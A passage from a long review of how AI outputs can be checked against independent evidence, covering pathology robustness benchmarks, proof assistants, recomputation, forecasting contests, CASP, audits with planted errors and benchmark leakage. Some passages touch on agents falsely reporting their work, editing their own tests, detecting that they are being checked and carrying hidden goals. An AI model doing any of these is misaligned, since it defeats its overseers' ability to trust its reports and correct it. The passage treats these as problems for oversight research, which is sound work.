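Kömen and colleagues extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres in a benchmark called PathoROB. All 20 models had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, reports that the models' features identified the source hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Correcting the images or the features afterwards made such errors less likely but did not eliminate them.

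PathoROB also uses the name "robustness index", but for a different calculation. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the hospital, and those that share neither. The index is

SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same class from other hospitals, and OS counts neighbours with other classes from the same hospital. It runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences balance at 0.5.

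Suppose that 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours have the same cancer type, 40 come from the same hospital, and 25 share both. The older index is 30/40, or 0.75. PathoROB's index uses only the 5 neighbours that share just the cancer type and the 15 that share just the hospital, so it is 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25. This difference in formula is why Phikon-v2 can have an index of 0.74 in one study and 0.47 in another without having changed. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the older index, but with 25 neighbours instead of 50, so its values are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues either.

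### Training models to ignore the scanner

Two research groups reported in 2026 that further training can make existing models more robust. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The models also did better overall on other tasks. But the gains in robustness were uneven. On the Dutch lymph-node slides, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.02 to 0.70, while the original Phikon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

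*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that Filiot and colleagues did not publish their training method, and describes an open alternative called SPECTRA. The training images show the same tissue samples under ten staining procedures and five scanners. The model receives a tile made with one combination of staining procedure and scanner, and learns to find the matching tissue among 900 tiles made with another. Since all 900 have the same stain and scanner, the model can find the match only from the tissue.

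SPECTRA raised the index of Phikon-v2 from 0.47 to 0.84 and brought six other models to between 0.89 and 0.91. These figures can be compared with those of Filiot and colleagues because both studies use PathoROB's formula and report nearly identical starting values for the models they share. However, SPECTRA's developers used PathoROB to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so it was not a held-out test. The results on tasks that did not influence this choice are better evidence. All seven models improved on average at predicting gene activity and at 38 classification tasks on CPTAC slides.

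The matched images vary the stain and the scanner, but all of the sections come from the same prepared blocks of tissue. So a model cannot learn from them to ignore differences in how hospitals preserve tissue before cutting it.

### Samples hidden by a good average

Grisi and colleagues argue that an average index can conceal patches for which the hospital still dominates. PathoROB's index also omits any patch that has no SO or OS neighbours close enough to count. On the Dutch slides, more than half of the patches dropped out in this way for every model. Grisi and colleagues therefore give each patch its own margin,

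(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches of other classes from the same hospital. A negative margin means that the hospital has more influence than the biology.

On the Dutch slides, Virchow2 and a model called CONCH both had a median margin of 0.20, among the best. Yet the margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and 22% with CONCH. Across the 20 models, this share ranged from 9% to 99%. In all three datasets, every model had a negative average margin on its worst tenth of patches. Grisi and colleagues did not test the newly fine-tuned versions, which may have fewer patches with zero or negative margins.

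A model can still classify a patch correctly when the patch's margin is negative. With any of the 20 models, simple classifiers told tumour from normal tissue on the Dutch slides with at least 92% accuracy. The danger comes when hospital and diagnosis are linked in the training data. When Grisi and colleagues deliberately created such links, classifiers that used models with lower median margins lost more accuracy. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.93, depending on the dataset, when the test patches came from hospitals represented in training.

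Researchers can calculate the margin only if they have labels for the factor that might interfere. Hospitals are easy to label, but if a laboratory changes its stain halfway through a study and nobody records the change, neither the margin nor a split by hospital will reveal the problem.

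## Which AI oversight settings have a separate source of truth?

A laboratory can sequence a tumour the same way whatever a network has predicted about it. People who oversee AI systems that write proofs, programs or policy advice want an equally separate check. How separate it can be depends mostly on the task. The check should meet the same four conditions as a molecular test: its result should change when the truth changes (response), it should not share the model's errors, the model should be unable to see or affect it (isolation), and it should reach the cases that people will rely on (coverage).

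### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The author writes the theorem and the proof in the proof assistant's formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If any step has a gap, the program rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on how an AI system found the proof or how persuasively it explains it.

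Formal proof checking is closer to an ideal check than any molecular test. The checker's core program does not rely on the AI's reasoning, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake, and the AI can influence the result only through the file it submits. People still have to run the program themselves and check which axioms the proof uses, because a proof could assume the theorem as an axiom.

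The weak point is the statement of the theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A correct formal version is "for every whole number n, there is a p such that p is greater than n and both p and p + 2 are prime". Someone might instead write "for every whole number n, there is a p such that if p is greater than n, then both p and p + 2 are prime". That version is trivially true. If whole numbers start at 0, we can take p = 0, which is never greater than n, so the "if" never applies. The proof assistant would correctly accept a one-line proof of this version, but that proof wouldn't show that there are infinitely many such pairs.

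Definitions can also make a formal statement differ from what its author meant. Lean's main library defines division by zero as zero, so a formula containing 1/x has a value at x = 0 that its author may not have intended. Somebody who understands the mathematics therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it still relies on human inspection, which can miss errors. The risk is greater if the AI system also wrote the formal statement, because it may have misread the question in a way that makes the proof easy.

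A proof assistant can check only formal statements. It can check whether a theorem about a bridge follows from its assumptions, but not whether the steel in the bridge satisfies them.

### Answers that someone can recompute

Some answers are hard to find but easy to recompute. A recent example comes from cryptography. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that many programs use for digital signatures. Each curve came with a seed, a long number that determines part of the curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had picked them to produce curves with a secret weakness. The best story was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, had derived them from a joke along the lines of "Bob and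 Jerry rule".

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a different origin, an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the procedure, which gives the generator the time in seconds, tries 20 bytes of its output as a seed, and moves on to the next 20 if the resulting curve is unsuitable. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a new program that follows this procedure. With the clock at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the curves.

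We can estimate the chance of a coincidental match. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the published seeds all appear within roughly the first 7,000 candidates, so someone searching for a match could have tried about 440 billion numbers. A seed has 160 bits, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values, so a search of this size would have about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁶ chance of hitting a particular seed by accident. People can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude's reasoning or even knowing what it was. A bug shared by both programs would not produce the published number, and neither Claude nor Valsorda could alter seeds that had been in print since 2000.

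We learn less from the match about the people involved. Valsorda's program finds 21 acceptable seeds at the times in question, but the agency published only 10 of them, and nobody has explained why it left out the other 11. Valsorda suggests that one of the original programs may have had a bug. But even if the agency could choose among the times and the early candidates, it had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The best-known proposal for how someone could have rigged the curves needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options.

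Recomputation works when someone can write down the procedure that produces the answer and everyone accepts the data it uses. If the data are wrong, a second calculation will repeat the error. For example, a hospital that recalculated a model's sensitivity from the same mislabelled tumours would get the same wrong figure.

### Software that has to pass tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an AI system writes a leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by 4. The function would pass tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but give the wrong answer for 2100, which is not a leap year because century years must be divisible by 400. Tests detect errors only on the inputs they use, so passing them is good evidence about those inputs and only suggestive about others.

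How independent tests are of a model's code depends on who wrote them. A model that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year could write a test that expects 2100 to be one, and its function would pass. A person who wrote the tests from the calendar rules, without seeing the code, would be less likely to make the same mistake. Tests also vary widely in how isolated they are from the model. A coding agent often works in the same folder as its tests and may be able to edit them. Even tests written by human experts can have flaws that make them reject correct programs.

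A second AI system can extend coverage by looking for inputs that break the code. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, points out that people who would struggle to find a bug can often confirm one when shown the line and an input that triggers it. Running the program on that input shows whether the bug is real, so nobody has to trust the second system. But no single run could confirm a report that the code has no more bugs.

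### Forecasts that events resolve

Nobody knows the answer when a forecast is made, so it is easy to keep the answer from the forecaster. The forecaster commits to a probability, and the event later happens or does not. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five, so organisers score forecasters over many questions.

One common rule scores a forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 80% will score ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not, for an average of −0.50. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 99% will score slightly better when the event happens but average −0.93, because the score falls to ln 0.01 = −4.61 when it does not. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting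 the true probability, even though nobody ever observes it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. This is consistent with the teams being equally good but doesn't prove it, since the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 points either way. Even with that uncertainty, the professionals' lead has shrunk greatly since the second quarter of 2025, when it was 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, which compares AI systems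 with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

The main weakness of forecasting as a check is that organisers choose questions that will have a clear answer within months, and skill at these may not carry over to questions about the next thirty years. Predictions and outcomes can also influence each other. Testing a model on past events avoids the wait, but the answers may have leaked into its training data or search results. A widely followed forecast can change what people do, as predictions of survival can change how doctors treat patients.

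### Blind tests in the laboratory

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is the most developed arrangement for testing scientific predictions. Every two years since 1994, it has tested programs that use the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain to predict the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. Biologists can easily read the sequence, but measuring the shape may take months or years of work with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance.

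In the process described in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet released. The organisers publish the sequences, research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare the predicted shapes with the experimental results without knowing which group submitted each one. For the 2026 round, PDBj, the Japanese branch of the Protein Data Bank, told laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference talks and public databases until the prediction phase was over.

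Like the silent trial of EAGLE, the lung cancer model, this prevents developers from fitting their programs to the answers, which are unpublished. It goes further because many competing groups predict the same targets and none of them does the scoring. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that the 2024 round had 110 research groups, 101 targets and more than 128,000 submissions.

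According to CASP, programs first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018, and by 2020 many predicted structures were about as accurate as experimental ones. Predictions of complexes, in which several molecules fit together, improved greatly in 2022, but progress then seemed to level off in some areas. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that in 2024 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

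Results from the 2026 round came out at the end of November. CASP (2026) describes tens of thousands of models from over 100 research centres. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and complexes. Their account comes from the supercomputing centre and gives rankings. A first place shows that a method beat its rivals on the same targets, but to use a predicted structure, a biologist needs to know how far it is from the measured one.

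The contests also give a reason not to let a system judge its own work. In 2024, two groups stood out when assessors scored each group's best submitted model for a complex. Their lead shrank when assessors scored only the model each group had listed first, because the groups were not especially good at telling which of their models was best. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) finds an extreme version of this problem in general-purpose coding agents, which predicted structures reasonably well when they could use biological databases, but chose between their own attempts barely better than chance.

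CASP does not fully meet every condition. Crystallographers sometimes start from a predicted structure when they interpret their X-ray data, so an error in the prediction could carry over into the measurement. Coverage is a bigger limitation, since the targets are molecules whose structures some laboratory has chosen to study and managed to solve. Molecules that keep changing shape are hard to measure, and only two of the 101 targets in 2024 were collections of shapes instead of a single structure.

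### An agent's report and the computer's records

An AI agent that works on a computer usually finishes by reporting what it did. The computer keeps separate records, such as logs of the commands run, files changed and messages sent. Suppose an agent reports that it checked 200 invoices. If the database log shows that it opened only 140 of them, a reviewer can tell that the report is false without understanding the invoices.

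The log's errors are independent of the agent's because the logging program writes an entry whenever a file opens, whatever the agent later reports. The check requires almost no resources and is available immediately. Isolation depends entirely on permissions. The log is good evidence when it is kept on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, rather than in a folder the agent can edit.

Records show what an agent did but give little evidence of how well it did it. Even if the log shows that the agent opened all 200 invoices, the agent could have missed ten errors. To find out, someone would have to recheck some of the invoices or plant errors in advance.

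### Audits with planted errors

In all the settings above, people need a way to find a truth that already exists or will exist. Researchers can also create a known answer by planting an error themselves and seeing whether someone finds it.

Testing methods of scalable oversight requires tasks that are realistic, too hard for people to judge alone, and yet have known answers. Real tasks rarely have all three properties. Leike recommends another researcher's solution, which is to add a subtle flaw to a real answer from an AI system and run a randomised trial. Some evaluators see the original answer and others see the flawed version, with or without help from an AI assistant, and researchers count how often each group finds the flaw. In an early experiment of this kind, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a language model.

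A member of Leike's audience objected that an evaluator might learn to recognise signs that someone has altered the text, without getting better at finding natural mistakes. Leike agreed that this is hard to avoid, especially when one AI system plants the flaws and a similar one helps to find them. Relying on signs of alteration would be a form of confounding, like relying on the site signatures on tumour slides.

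*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, September 2026) tested an AI system as an evaluator by giving it work with planted errors. Lavinda, a chemistry instructor, wrote up lab results for making adipic acid, a raw material for nylon, as if a student were reporting them, and asked the free version of ChatGPT to calculate the yield and assess the work. One set of results was sound, and five others each had a planted error, such as a melting point 18 °C too low or too little hydrogen peroxide for the amount of product.

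ChatGPT found three of the five errors. Lavinda then wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and ChatGPT found the other two. Its responses also began to include doubts about the sound results, although it kept the correct yield. A prompt suggesting that something is wrong can therefore raise an evaluator's sensitivity but lower its specificity, and only the sound case could show the lower specificity.

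One of the missed errors was a starting material volume of 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT used the figure as written, concluded that the peroxide would run out first, and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. When it later identified the unit error, it kept the same yield, though the correct one was about 55.5%. An audit that recorded only whether ChatGPT found the error would not have revealed that the yield was still wrong.

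Five cases are too few to show how often ChatGPT would catch such errors. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for three out of five would run from about 15% to 95%. Lavinda ran each case once and scored the answers knowing which cases had errors. Some of the altered cases also differed from the sound one in ways other than the planted error. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy.

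Researchers can extend the method from errors to motives by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking auditors who do not know the goal to find it. As long as the goal stays secret, the check is well isolated and its result is clear. Coverage is again the problem, because a goal that researchers planted over a few weeks may leave different traces from one that developed unnoticed during ordinary training.

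### How the settings compare

The delays and costs below are rough judgements for a typical case.

| Setting | Response | Independent errors | Isolation | Coverage | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Very strong for the formal statement | Strong, unless the AI also wrote the statement | Strong if people run the checker | Claims that someone can state formally | Seconds to hours | Low to check, often high to formalise |
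| Recomputation | Very strong | Strong if the data are sound | Strong | Answers with a known procedure and shared data | Minutes to days | Low |
| Software tests | Strong on tested inputs | Weak if one model wrote code and tests | Weak if the agent can edit the tests | Tested inputs | Seconds to hours | Low |
| Forecasts | Strong over many questions | Strong | Strong, unless the forecast changes the event | Clear questions that resolve soon | Weeks to years | Low |
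| Blind laboratory tests | Strong | Mostly strong | Strong while results stay secret | Whatever laboratories can measure | Months | High |
| System records | Strong for actions | Strong | Depends on the agent's permissions | Recorded actions, but not their quality | Seconds | Very low |
| Planted errors | Strong for the planted error | Strong with blinded scoring | Strong while the answer stays secret | Errors like the planted ones | Hours to weeks | Moderate |

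Coverage is incomplete in every row, and it is harder to improve than independence or isolation. People can improve independence by writing the tests themselves and isolation by moving a log to another machine, but they usually have to wait for the outcome of a thirty-year forecast.

### Advice that nobody can check in time

Suppose a government asks an AI system how to reform pensions over the next forty years. The outcome will come too late to help the government decide whether to trust the system. Even then, as with a single patient's treatment, people will see only what happened under the option they chose, and nobody can randomly assign a thousand similar countries to different reforms. Leike gives economic policy as an example of a task where it is unclear whether people have a good way to tell what is good.

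Conceptual safety research, which here means work that neither experiments nor formal proofs can currently settle, is in a similar position. An example is an argument that some training method would keep an AI system honest even if the system were far more capable than its overseers. Experiments on weaker systems are relevant, but the dispute is over whether their results carry over to stronger ones.

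Parts of such work can often be checked. A pension plan relies on arithmetic that an actuary can recompute and on forecasts of next year's birth rate. A safety argument may contain a theorem or a prediction about current models. Checking these parts is worthwhile because an error in one can invalidate the whole argument. But even if these parts are all right, the conclusion can still be wrong, because it also depends on claims that nobody has checked.

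Leike is fairly optimistic about safety research and thinks it is easier to evaluate than to produce. If an AI assistant points to a flaw in an argument, a researcher can often confirm that the flaw is real. That seems right, but as with bug-hunting, an assistant that reports no flaws may have missed the one consideration that matters, and the researcher has no test for that.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

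Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, but several people can each recognise certain wrong ones. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (October 2025) show how to estimate a system's accuracy from these people's judgments. For example, when a diagnosis is difficult, a cardiologist may not know what the patient has but can rule out heart disease.

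The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether their option is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary label, which identifies one wrong option. Because the specialist was chosen at random, that option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

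Let A be the AI system's true accuracy and q the share of complementary labels that it avoids, meaning that it did not choose the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct answer always avoids the label. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), since only one of the K − 1 wrong options is the one the system chose. So

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

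With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of answer options and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, they need about 386 complementary labels to match 100 ordinary ones when there are four options, and about 2,670 when there are twenty. Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds of label, and they report that complementary labels can be used in training to improve AI agents.

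The formula assumes that specialists never rule out the correct answer. Suppose there are 4,000 questions with four options each, and specialists wrongly say no 10% of the time when the option they are asked about is correct. They will be asked about the correct option 1,000 times and reject it 100 times, so 100 of the 3,100 complementary labels will be wrong. A system with 70% accuracy avoids the ruled-out option for 2,700 of the 3,000 correct labels and, if its errors are unrelated to the specialists', for 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Its estimated accuracy is then 64% instead of 70%. If the system tended to miss the same unusual cases as the specialists, the estimate would be higher and the shared errors would go unnoticed.

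The method therefore gets more out of human judgement when expertise is scattered, but it does not provide a separate measurement. It also needs a fixed list of options that includes the right one. An open-ended question about pension reform has no such list, and an economist who rules out one plan may be no more reliable than the AI system that proposed it.

### Spot checks and the rule of three

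If a good check exists but is too expensive to use on every case, people can use it on a random sample. The rule of three gives a simple bound when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

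because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 1% at 95% confidence. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

The bound applies to the average error rate across all the kinds of cases in the sample. Suppose an AI system is wrong on 20% of cases of one rare type, which makes up 1% of all cases, and is never wrong otherwise. Its overall error rate is 0.2%, and 300 random checks have a 55% chance of finding no errors. The conclusion that the error rate is below 1% would be true, but it would not help someone with a case of the rare type. The bound also does not apply to next year's cases if they differ from this year's, or to a system that can detect when people are checking it.

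The rule also assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(nd). Planted errors can be used to estimate d. If an evaluator catches 60% of errors, as ChatGPT did at first in Lavinda's test, 300 clean checks would bound the error rate at 1.7%. At 15%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the bound would be almost 7%. If planted errors are easier to find than real ones, the estimate of d is likely to be too high.

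For long-range policy advice, d is unknown and may be close to zero for the errors that matter most. If an expert reads 300 policy papers and finds nothing wrong, that shows only that the papers look right to that expert. Spot checks help when measuring every case would take too many resources, but they still require an independent way to measure whether the advice is right.

### Training where answers exist and hoping for transfer

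Another approach is to train an AI system on tasks that people can check, such as mathematics, programming and experimental science, and hope that it becomes reliable on tasks they cannot check. Yin and colleagues describe two related lines of research. In easy-to-hard generalisation, researchers train an evaluator on easy problems and use it to supervise work on harder ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, they train a strong model on the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor and test whether it outperforms that supervisor.

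There is a reasonable case that some reasoning skills learned in experimental science would transfer to AI safety research. Good experimental work takes a lot of conceptual thinking, such as noticing that two laboratories disagree because they are measuring different things. An AI system that learned to do this in biology might also notice when a safety argument uses one word in two senses. Companies will pay for systems that reason well about science, so safety researchers will not be the only ones developing this skill.

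The case against is that training rewards a system for passing the check, which may teach it either careful reasoning or habits that work only when a check exists. Even a system that has learned careful reasoning might not apply it. ChatGPT had the chemistry knowledge to find all five of Lavinda's errors, but it applied that knowledge to two of them only after a hint that something was wrong.

Researchers can test for transfer by holding back a whole field from training. They could train a system on mathematics and programming, then score its forecasts or its predictions of protein structures. If it did no better than before the training, that would be strong evidence against relying on transfer to policy advice. An improvement would be weaker evidence in favour, because forecasts and predicted protein structures can still be checked against answers. EAGLE's developers similarly could not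 check its predictions for tumours with too little tissue left to sequence, but they could see that EAGLE tended to do worse as tissue became scarcer. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how performance changes as tasks become harder to check.

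## How do confounding, leakage and shared errors defeat these checks on AI systems?

Researchers often run a backtest to avoid waiting for events to settle a forecast. They pick a past date, ask a model about events after that date, and score its answers immediately. The test is fair only if the model has had no access to information from after that date.

### Forecasts of events that have already happened

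The choice of questions can give away the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already known to be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another needed no forecasting for reasons like this. The remedy is to use only questions for which the answer would be known by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be.

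Another problem is that questions researchers write from news reports after the event can reveal their own answers. For example, nobody would ask whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset that includes this one.

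Leakage also comes through search engines. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 settled questions, with Google set to return only pages from before each question opened. A language model then graded about 100 pages per question for leaks. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. One page was a missile-test tracker, first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Another page had a 2016 article that leaked nothing, but its sidebar showed a headline from 2023.

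El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, a model scored 0.108 when it read the pages with serious leaks and 0.242 when it read only clean ones. With no pages at all it scored 0.244, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the leaks. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, since these 93 were selected for having leaks.

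Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, made a similar comparison with a better control. They recorded what search services returned every two days while the questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions, with date filters on, and had the model Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from each set of results:

| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results all but gave away | Brier score |
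|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

(The 10% in the first row are mostly false alarms or facts that were already public.)

On all 144 settled questions, prediction-market prices scored 0.176, and none of the models beat them using the recorded results. A researcher who relied on Exa's date filter would probably have concluded that the model was far better than the market.

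Removing pages with later information would not fully prevent leakage, because today's search engines also rank old pages using later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. A model can also look as good as human forecasters by finding their forecasts online and copying them. Tao and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by saving the original search results, and they hide any result that shows the market price.

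The safest test still uses questions about the future. Researchers who save the search results can repeat the test later with different settings, but only on models released before the questions opened.

### New proteins that resemble old ones

In some fields, new test cases can be so similar to old ones that testing a model only on data published after its training cutoff does not prevent leakage. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and several AI models predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together. If a structure published after the cutoff shows a familiar protein with a slightly altered drug, the model can predict it correctly by reproducing the earlier structure from its training data.

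The Runs N' Poses benchmark, released in 2025, tests for this by sorting protein–ligand complexes according to how closely they resemble the training data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) describes it as containing 2,600 complexes and uses three measures of similarity. The first compares the proteins' amino-acid sequences. The second divides the number of small structural features that two ligands share by the number found in either. The third is the benchmark's own measure.

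*Pearl* (2025), which describes a rival model, reports that AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, succeeded on 74.4% of the benchmark. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3 and 15.6% to 27.8% for three other models on the complexes least like the training data. The two studies may have scored success differently, and the 28.9% comes from only 90 ligands, so the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 39%. Even so, the overall figure would badly mislead a chemist working on an unfamiliar protein.

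*PoseBusters* (2023), which tested earlier models on a different benchmark, suggests that inherent difficulty is not the main reason models do worse on unfamiliar complexes. Deep-learning methods did worse on proteins less similar to those in a standard training set, while traditional docking programs did about equally well whether or not the proteins were similar. If the less similar proteins were harder for any method, the traditional programs should have done worse on them too.

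In a similarity-controlled split, close relatives of the training cases are left out of the test or reported separately. Mismatched dates can still cause leakage. Laboratories often deposit a structure in the public database months before its release, so a benchmark based on release dates can count a structure as new even though a training set based on deposit dates already includes it. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 of the complexes in Runs N' Poses, more than a fifth of the benchmark, for this reason.

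### Coding tests that reject good code and accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, suffered from leakage and a flawed reference test. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. The model then changes the code, and its answer counts as correct if the changed code passes tests the model has not seen.

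*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Usually, the faulty problems had tests that required one particular way of writing the solution or checked for features that the description did not mention. In one case, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

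OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, compared with the 80.9% that the best model had already reached.

Some models had information about the problems that the descriptions did not give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to try to elicit solutions from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. A higher score on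 the faulty problems may therefore mainly reflect prior exposure to the answers.

OpenAI audited problems that a model had often failed, where tests were likely to have rejected good code. An audit like this leaves most wrongly accepted answers undiscovered, as does retesting only the tumours on which two tests disagree. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran new, stronger tests on 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted, and 19.8% failed. The top-ranked system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Some of the new tests may also be too strict, since a language model helped to write them.

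*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used human reviewers as the reference instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

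This shows that code can pass the tests without being good enough to use. Maintainers also reject working code for poor style, so the half of the solutions they rejected were not necessarily all wrong. The AI systems could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, and the newest of them dated from 2025.

An audit should include random samples of both accepted and rejected solutions to find both kinds of error. Unpublished problems reduce the risk of leakage. Switching to another public benchmark may not help much. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the withdrawal came in July, after an audit found that almost 30% of the benchmark's tests were broken.

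### A contamination check that flags innocent models

OpenAI could recognise memorised answers because some tests required details that were almost impossible to guess. Memorisation is usually harder to spot. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes models that read old central-bank statements to help predict inflation. If a model reads a statement from 2021 and predicts that prices will rise, the prediction might come from the text or from memorised information about what happened next.

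The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the model does better on the earlier events, researchers suspect that it remembers the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this comparison is confounded. They tested five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. This is probably because models know more about the world as it was near their cutoff, which legitimately helps them forecast events soon afterwards.

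Collecting more questions does not solve this. Before the cutoff, researchers can measure only

measured error = honest error − reduction due to memory.

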